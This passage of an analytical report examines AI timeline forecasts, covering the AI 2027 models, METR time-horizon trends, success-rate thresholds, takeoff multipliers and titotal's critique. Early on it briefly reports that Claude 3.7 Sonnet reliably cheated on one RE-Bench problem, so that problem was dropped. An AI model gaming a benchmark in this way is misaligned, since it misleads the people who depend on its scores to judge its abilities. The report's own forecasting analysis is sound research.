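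### From a benchmark to the job

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering problems, and estimates how much an AI that had mastered it would still lack. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because agents could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

The best AI score was about 0.6, close to the median of 0.66 for people who had worked for eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached that level in 2026.

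They then listed the gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap, with median size in months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
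| Vague instructions and no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specific work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed and thirty times the copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The largest gap in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasts is the time horizon itself. They calculated it starting from METR's doubling time, so the two methods are less independent than they appear. If METR's trend is misleading about real work, both methods give misleading dates.

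FutureSearch got a much larger total mainly because it was more pessimistic about the other gaps, especially working without feedback. It noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so agents might lose more than humans do when nobody provides a score. Jurkovic estimated this gap partly from METR's data, which suggested that AI performance was 7 to 15 months behind on messier tasks compared with tidier ones. Lifland expected skill at long projects to carry over to vague ones, but he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

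### Adding AI's help with research

In both methods, AI speeds up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic express this as a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up improvements in algorithms. They expected the multiplier to rise as the remaining gaps closed, reaching 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) once companies had a superhuman coder. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress a little under five times as fast.

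This assumption had a large effect. Lifland's median from the first method was August 2027. Without the assumption, his central inputs, including the two smaller adjustments, give July 2028 with superexponential growth and July 2031 with exponential growth.

The model overstated the effect in two ways. One was a bug, which the group reported in December 2025, in how the code calculated the multiplier between its starting and ending values. Halfway through the rise from 1.1 to 8.5, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months.

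The second mistake was conceptual. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that if AI doubles researchers' speed, algorithms improve twice as fast. But by the time such an AI exists, researchers will already have found many of the easier improvements. Lifland gave AXRP an extreme example, in which an AI makes research a million times faster but algorithms are already close to their limit. The AI would improve those algorithms very little, although it would speed up today's research enormously.

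Lifland corrected this in May 2025, which alone moved the first method's median 13 months later. Together with some smaller changes, the correction moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second method's from December 2028 to March 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the original model did, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point.

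The table gives the median year for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |
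| Trend extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | – | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |

The three forecasters' overall judgements also allow for factors outside the models. All three put the median arrival of the superhuman coder after 2027, the scenario's year, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the original simulations. Lifland gave the second method substantially more weight because it directly estimates the gaps between benchmarks and real work.

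### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes that computing power for training stays the same. Three more milestones follow. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, but 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates the best researcher at an AI company from the median one, measured in doublings of skill. The last is artificial superintelligence.

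For each step they estimated how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
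| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The multiplier rises exponentially from one milestone to the next. If a step would take humans $Y$ years and the multiplier rises from $m_0$ to $m_1$, the time it takes is

$$t = Y\,\frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}.$$

Four years of human work becomes about five months, 19 years becomes three and a half months, and 95 years becomes two months. Altogether, 118 years of human research fits into about ten months. The published median is 13 months because the simulation also includes uncertainty in each step.

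The result depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 5, those 118 years of work would take nearly 24 years.

To get the multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with code being written about 100 times faster, then allowed for everything that would still take time, such as waiting for experiments to run. If coding took almost no time, teams could give all the company's chips to the most promising project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before wasting compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a factor for each benefit, multiplied these to get 5.8, and rounded down to 5.

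The same approach gave a 417-fold speedup for the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 considered too high, so it used surveys instead. One asked how much slower research would be with a tenth of the compute, and AI 2027 settled on 40% of the normal speed. This implied that making researchers 30 times faster, with the same chips, would make progress only about seven times faster. Adjusting for the extra copies, for every copy being as good as the best researcher, and for copies sharing the same blind spots raised the speedup to 26-fold. A survey of five current and former employees of AI companies led to a similar figure of 24.

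The higher multipliers come from estimates of research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland squared this number, because the superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, and got a roughly tenfold increase. They assume that taste can improve far beyond the best human level, but nobody has evidence from that range.

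The estimate of 19 human-only years rests on a similar chain of guesses. AI 2027 assumes that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as a median researcher, and five more to build one as good as the best. That raises total research effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone is twice as far away, so effort must rise by half two more times, to about 34 years, or 19 more than 15. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the next one would take 60 human-only years, and about 11 months of actual time instead of three and a half.

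Their central case implies that each doubling of research effort produces four doublings in the value of AI research labour. Chan and colleagues put this ratio, $r$, between 1.2 and 1.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their higher figure by arguing that other estimates mostly measure how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older systems, and so miss abilities the older algorithms could never have reached. But those abilities are hard to measure, so their value of $r$, the most important number in the takeoff forecast, is largely a judgement.

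### What a faster trend implies about takeoff

The AI Futures Project said it used METR's time horizon trend only to estimate when AI would code better than humans. The trend is not an input to any of these estimates of takeoff speed. A different doubling time would change the forecast date for that milestone, but the forecast would still put superintelligence 13 months later. Even so, a steeper trend led people to expect a faster takeoff, for several reasons.

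People conflate timelines with takeoff. A steeper trend brings the superhuman coder and superintelligence forward by the same amount, so people have less time to prepare, but the takeoff between the two is no shorter.

The doublings since 2024 seem too fast to be explained by AI speeding up its own development. Jurkovic estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and Lifland roughly agreed. Since algorithms account for about half of progress, even the top of that range would make overall progress only 15% faster, cutting a seven-month doubling time to about six months. Reaching 4.5 months would take a speed-up of more than 50%. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results and can speed up progress without any feedback loop.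 It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute.

The 45-month calculation includes no help from AI, although its superexponential curve can look like an intelligence explosion because it rises to infinity on a definite date. The calculation assumes only that each doubling of task length is easier than the last. In May 2025, Lifland treated this as a separate source of acceleration from AI research automation, and a model can include either one without the other. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) allowed for slightly superexponential horizons over the following two years but saw no particular reason to expect AI progress in general to become qualitatively faster.

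The curve's shape affects how much warning people get before the superhuman coder arrives. Going from a one-week horizon to Lifland's ten years takes about 40 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 13 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. On the faster curve, companies would have much less time to work with AI that can do a week's work but still needs close supervision.

Whether this also shortens the period after the coder arrives depends on which tasks become easier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth is already superexponential for large software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes, but that poor judgement still limits AI on many other tasks. Choosing good experiments depends heavily on judgement, and Lifland told AXRP that a very fast takeoff would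 probably come mostly from research taste.

Lifland himself gives the strongest argument that an early superhuman coder is evidence of a fast takeoff. If the coder arrives soon, it probably did not need much more compute or many better algorithms, and the later milestones might then need less as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that most obstacles that would prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would prevent the coder too.

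This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much AI improves for a given amount of compute and research, while METR's chart shows how much it improves per year. If horizons grew faster because companies spent more, the chart is little help in predicting how quickly AI would improve on the fixed supply of chips that the takeoff forecast assumes. Lifland's later model addresses this by relating horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time.

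The argument also applies best to the step from coder to researcher, which takes about four of the 13 months. The later steps depend on how far research taste can improve beyond the best humans, and a coder arriving early is much weaker evidence about that. If the coder arrived early, companies would also have fewer chips, and having less compute for AI researchers and their experiments would tend to slow takeoff.

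## May 2025 onward: success at 50%, 80% or 99%

Lifland and Jurkovic started their forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, while METR's headline figure for the same model, its 50% time horizon, was nearly an hour. Both figures come from the same runs. The right one for a forecast depends on how reliably AI must do research work before a company can hand it over.

### The 80% results

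METR chose 50% mainly because it is the easiest success rate to estimate. In its logistic curve, the horizon at any other success rate $p$ depends on the slope $\beta$ as well as on the 50% horizon $h$:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so an error in the slope moves the 80% horizon even when $h$ is exactly right.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. Both doubled at nearly the same rate (every 204 days at 80% and every 207 at 50%), so the stricter threshold lowers the trend line while barely changing its slope. The gap is 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months if horizons double every seven months.

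The 80% figure is weaker evidence than its place beside the headline number suggests. METR describes it as an afterthought, included as a robustness check. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model solves more long tasks but does no better on short ones, the curve gets shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at anything.

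The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems to have widened as models improved. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, which was 25 minutes, five and a half times shorter than its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour, about ten times shorter. METR (2026) then refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on these short tasks had more than doubled the ratio between the two horizons.

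METR also tried giving every model the same slope. Of the curves it tested, that one best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it puts the gap at about five. So the widening is probably mostly an effect of the curve. It may also explain why the speed-up since 2024 is harder to see on the 80% chart, as foxphilip observes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

Analysts also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the same runs and defines the horizon in two ways, for a task of typical difficulty for its length and for a task picked at random. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% they differ by roughly a factor of ten, because very hard tasks can lower the average success rate more than very easy ones, capped at 100%, can raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave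 about 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

METR's researchers replied that their curve comes closer to the random-task definition, which both sides consider the useful one, because the fit includes both easy and hard tasks. A statistician working with METR had also used that definition and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, partly by leaving out tasks whose lengths were only estimates. Assuming exponential growth, the reanalysis puts a one-month 80% horizon in February 2029 under the typical-task definition and in October 2030 under the random-task definition.

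### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 different tasks without a failure, so a smaller set could not distinguish it from a somewhat better or worse agent. METR's whole suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

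The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The tasks would have to be short too, which makes them hard to time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

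METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so close. This is a reasonable guess, but their similarity is weak evidence for it, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler relationship between task length and success. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success rate then falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays:

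$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

This pattern would appear, for example, if each task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord thinks that if the pattern holds, current agents are probably bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model also explains why horizons at different success rates double together. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, all the horizons double in the same period.

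Ord fitted the curve to METR's results for six agents. It fit some agents better than METR's curve did and others worse. Overall it did about as well, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord's curve implies that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord called the evidence merely suggestive, since it included no formal statistical comparison and covered only one set of tasks.

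The pooled results of the people METR timed did not fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better than agents at noticing and fixing their mistakes. Or the results could mix strong and weak workers, which makes success fall more slowly on long tasks even if each person fails at a constant rate. Ord points out that mixing easy and hard tasks could also make an agent's success fall more slowly.

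Later data count against the constant failure rate that Ord's model assumes. The model requires the 50% horizon to be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the ratio has mostly been higher. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models and let the difficulty of a task for AI vary freely with its length. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Under Ord's model, by contrast, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones.

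### Converting a five-hour horizon

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, or 300 minutes. In Ord's model,

$$h_{99} = 300 \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} = 300 \times 0.0145 \approx 4.35 \text{ minutes}.$$

METR's curve needs a slope first. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, then $4^{1/\beta} = 5$, which gives $1/\beta = \ln 5/\ln 4 \approx 1.161$. At 99% the bracket in METR's formula is 1/99, so

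$$h_{99} = \frac{300}{99^{1.161}} \approx \frac{300}{207} \approx 1.4 \text{ minutes}.$$

| | Ord's model | METR's curve with a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 46 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4.35 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Doublings until the 99% horizon is 5 hours | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Time needed at seven months per doubling | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |

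The two 99% horizons differ by a factor of three, which shifts the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about 11 months at the seven-month pace. Assuming that research automation needs 99% success instead of 80% shifts it more, by four and a half to five and a half doublings, or roughly three years.

Ord's rule of thumb is that AI can do tasks with 80% success about two doublings, or 14 months, after it can do them with 50% success. The rule comes from METR's measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% time horizon was four times its 80% horizon. The half-life model implies 1.6 doublings, and the fivefold gap in the table implies 2.3. For 99% success, Ord estimates a delay of about four years.

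These delays hold only if the gap stays the same, and at 99% a small change in it has a large effect. If METR's curve had Ord's gap of 3.1, the 99% horizon in the example would be 7 minutes. With the tenfold gap METR reported for Opus 4.6, it would be about 9 seconds. A 99% horizon of a few minutes also lies inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. If 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could take an agent's 99% horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Neither 99% figure is a sound basis for a date.

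### Half the tasks, or every task half the time

GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon in every run and failed another third in every run, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on each task. The split is a little exaggerated, because METR runs each task only six to eight times, and an agent with a 90% chance on a task would pass all of those runs about half the time. But the pattern is general. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw with the probability the standard curve assigns.

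Repeated attempts at the same task mostly end the same way, which suggests that Ord's failure rate doesn't mainly reflect random slips. Longer tasks may be harder largely because they are more likely to contain something a particular agent can't do at all.

If an agent with an average success rate of 50% always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, a user who can tell in advance which tasks it gets right can delegate those with confidence. For a user who can't tell, retrying helps less than it would if each attempt were an independent coin toss, in which case four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. For example, if a third of the tasks always succeed, a third never do and a third succeed half the time, four attempts solve only about 65% of them, and no number of attempts solves more than two thirds.

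### The case for a low threshold

Those who think 50% is enough for automating research point out that a failed attempt is cheap if someone can recognise it. Let a task take a person $t$ hours to do and $c$ hours to check. If the person hands it to an agent once, checks the result and does the task alone when the agent fails, the expected time is $c + (1-p)t$. That saves time whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{t}.$$

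A five-hour task that takes half an hour to check is worth delegating at any success rate above 10%. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds on about half of such tasks, so its 80% horizon is irrelevant to the decision.

Computing costs are rarely an obstacle. Kwa and colleagues valued an engineer's time at about $144 an hour and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have. A company could therefore run several attempts at once and keep the best one, which earlier work had found substantially improves results on some of METR's tasks.

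Failed attempts also do less harm in AI research than in many kinds of work. Much of the research consists of code and small experiments for internal use, so a bad attempt wastes some computing power but harms no customer. The argument is strongest for jobs like making a program run faster without changing its output, where a test can check the result in seconds. It is weaker for short jobs. In a small METR trial on its own code, maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to judge a submission, and some of the fixes would have taken them only five minutes to write. For those fixes, an agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save the maintainers any time.

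People fail at tasks too, so some argue that the threshold should be the human success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which AI is still more reliable than the human baseliners. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the post projects human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. The idea is sensible, but the human data are poor. METR's method for models gives the baseliners a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. A model can therefore beat the baseliners much more easily than it could beat a researcher determined to finish.

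### The case for a high threshold

The opposing argument is that some mistakes go unnoticed. A bug in an experiment can produce a plausible result, and the next five experiments may build on it. METR accepts that some work that is hard to check and must be right is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggled to tell whether their own solutions were correct without tests or other quick feedback. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function when each query was costly.

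Suppose a project has 20 steps, each building on the last. An agent repeats each step until its work passes a check, and the check always accepts correct work but sometimes misses an error. If attempts are independent, the chance that the finished project contains no errors is:

| Agent's success rate per step | No check | Check catches 90% of errors | Check catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
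| 50% | About 1 in a million | 15% | 82% |
| 80% | 1% | 61% | 95% |

Without a check, even the 80% agent almost never finishes correctly. The 50% agent with the better check does better than the 80% agent with the worse one, so for long projects the quality of checking can matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%. The table overstates the benefit of retrying, because a person would have to do any step at which the agent never succeeds.

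In Ord's model, an 80% horizon is 22 times as long as a 99% horizon, so an agent with an 80% horizon of one working month has a 99% horizon of about one working day. A forecast that requires a very long 80% horizon therefore also requires near-perfect work on shorter tasks. The AI Futures Project's forecast does this for its Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers.

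In AI research, engineering work is often easy to check, but decisions about what to work on rarely are. Researchers can quickly test whether a training script runs faster, but may need months to learn that a research direction is worthless. Some experiments are also too expensive to repeat, so detecting a failure can do little to reduce the loss. A low success threshold suits forecasts of when AI will write most research code, but it is a poor guide to when AI could run the whole research process without people.

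Judgement also limits retrying, because someone has to recognise the good attempt among the bad ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running an agent ten more times doesn't help if none of its attempts is any good, and an AI that judges arguments worse than people do is a doubtful replacement for the human checker.

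## June to December 2025: the dispute over the shape of the curve

Switching to a different growth curve can move a forecast by twenty years, compared with a year or two for switching from a 50% to an 80% success rate. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, mostly about its growth curve, after reading the simulation code as well as the write-up. The forecasters replied briefly in a comment, and the AI Futures Project's longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* sets out their views as of early December 2025.

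### The reasons for a superexponential curve

Lifland had given a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In titotal's view, those probabilities were high for a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and the reasons behind them were weak.

One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after training and Grok 3 only one month after. But if older models went unreleased for longer, their abilities existed earlier than METR's chart shows, and horizons have grown more slowly than the chart suggests. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

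Another reason given was that longer projects need few extra skills. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, going from a one-month horizon to two months takes about 40% less effort than going from one day to two. titotal found this especially doubtful for language models, which learn from examples. An amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience, and there are far fewer examples of such jobs to learn from.

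The forecasters had also pointed to the speed-up in METR's data since 2024. A switch to a faster exponential trend or a one-time gain from new training methods would explain it equally well. Even if growth is accelerating, many accelerating curves never reach infinity. To show this, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched the past almost equally well. One had the same form as the *AI 2027* curve and reached infinity by 2030. The other accelerated gently and gave a horizon of a few months by then.

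The critique ended with six curves, each of which someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. None was titotal's own forecast. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Assumption | A month and a half (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
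| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs and AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 doubling time continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a ten-hour horizon | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique but drew the opposite conclusion about the odds. It said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, because of conceptual arguments about what very capable AI would be like, and it considered METR's data weak evidence either way. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* calls it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. The two positions are less opposed than the percentages make them look, since Hilton is discussing a fit to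 the data and the project is relying on an argument from outside it. They disagree about how far such an argument should override a straight line that fits the data.

### The starting horizon

The date on which the *AI 2027* curve reaches infinity does not depend on where it starts. By titotal's calculation, the curve would produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if AI began with a one-nanosecond horizon and needed a trillion-year one. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

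The project answered that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable AI is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. There are almost 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at 15 minutes and each earlier doubling took correspondingly longer, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the horizon reaches infinity after roughly 160 years.

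That resolves the nanosecond example and shows that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends on two numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. METR's data give a rough estimate of the current doubling time but very little evidence about whether it is shrinking.

### Running the model backwards

In another test, titotal ran the simulation's formulas backwards and compared the results with what had happened. For 2022, the formula for AI's help with research gave a speed-up factor of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down, although Jurkovic himself had estimated a small speed-up. With this formula included, the superexponential curve fit METR's older horizons badly. The curve labelled exponential fit better, although it also accelerated because the model added AI's help to every curve.

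Much of the mismatch came from the interpolation bug that moved Lifland's median by nine months. With the bug fixed, the speed-up factor never falls below 1 and the superexponential curve fits past horizons much better. The project admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since it had not run this test before publishing. The exponential version fits the oldest models worse than before, because its doubling time is 4.5 months while the long-run trend is closer to seven months.

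The project gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5 because their horizons come from METR's very short questions. This is a fair objection, but dropping those models also removes the data that best distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one.

The critique also found that the simulation for the forecasters' second method never used the S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores in the write-up. It used a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027.

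The curve also depended on a ceiling that the forecasters had set in advance, above the level of the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had nearly stopped improving on the benchmark. Few people would believe this, and titotal did not, but it shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve before growth has clearly slowed. The project replied that the fit had informed the forecasters' judgement. It also clarified the write-up and left RE-Bench out of its next model.

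### The graph that did not come from the model

The *AI 2027* website showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. No version of the timelines model had produced that curve. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the forecast used 10%. The chart also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had since added new models to versions of the chart and presented them as tentative support for the forecast.

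The project conceded that it should have plotted one of its simulations or said clearly that the curve was only an illustration. It later found that its code had also drawn the illustration incorrectly, shortening each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself. The incorrect curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical path. The project argued that it had understated its case, because new models would have looked better against the real forecast.

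It is right about the direction of the error. But the new results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, as the project acknowledged, and gave only slight evidence about whether the doubling time was getting shorter.

It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems they found, along with some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

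They still disagreed about whether such a model should guide anyone's decisions. titotal wrote that a physicist would want strong theory or a good record against data before relying on a model, and that some people were already making life choices based on *AI 2027*. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid making assumptions about AI's future, since even someone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming something about when AI will change the profession. He thinks an explicit estimate is easier to criticise and improve than an unstated one.

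### Whether superhuman AI needs an infinite horizon

The project still relied on the argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In its reply to titotal, it added two conditions that METR does not set. For a task to count as done, the AI must work at least as fast as a typical coder at the company and use no more than its share of the computing power.

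Lifland tested the idea by imagining the company's own coders running 100 times faster. A coder with a 2% chance of completing a task in the time allowed would get 100 attempts at the faster speed, so the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If that held for tasks of every length, the fast coders would have an infinite 80% horizon. The calculation assumes that the coders can tell which attempt worked and that the attempts are independent. Both assumptions are shaky for AI agents, whose repeated attempts at a task mostly end the same way.

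A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog in response to its December model objected that AI does not need an infinite horizon to outperform people. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of programming in total. An AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would match that whole career, and no person could finish a 200-year task. Chess engines have been far better than any human for years and keep improving steadily, yet their ratings are finite.

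Kokotajlo replied with a simple picture. Suppose that the quality of a person's work after time $t$ is $h_0 + ht$ and the quality of an AI's is $a_0 + at$. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, so $a_0$ is larger than $h_0$, but the person gains more from extra time, so $h$ is larger than $a$. The person catches up at

$$t^{*} = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a},$$

which plays the role of the AI's time horizon. As AI gets better at using time, $a$ approaches $h$ and the horizon grows. Once they are equal, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. The commenter objected that extra time brings diminishing returns and that every mind has a ceiling. Kokotajlo said that versions with curved lines behave in the same way.

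In this picture, the horizon could become infinite, but not necessarily soon. It becomes infinite on the date the gap $h - a$ reaches zero, if it ever does. If the gap instead halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals forever, which is METR's straight line.

The commenter is right that a superhuman coder could arrive while growth is still exponential. Kokotajlo accepted that combining an exponential trend with a lower required horizon was reasonable. The arrival date then depends heavily on the horizon required. The table starts from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, counts 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaves out any help from AI.

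| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, which the commenter thought might be enough | 8.6 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten years | 15.6 | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |
| 125 years, Lifland's requirement in the December model | 19.2 | Early 2032 | Late 2036 |

Lifland's long requirement and his superexponential curve partly offset each other in his forecast. His date would be much later without the superexponential curve, and much earlier if he kept the curve but required only a month.

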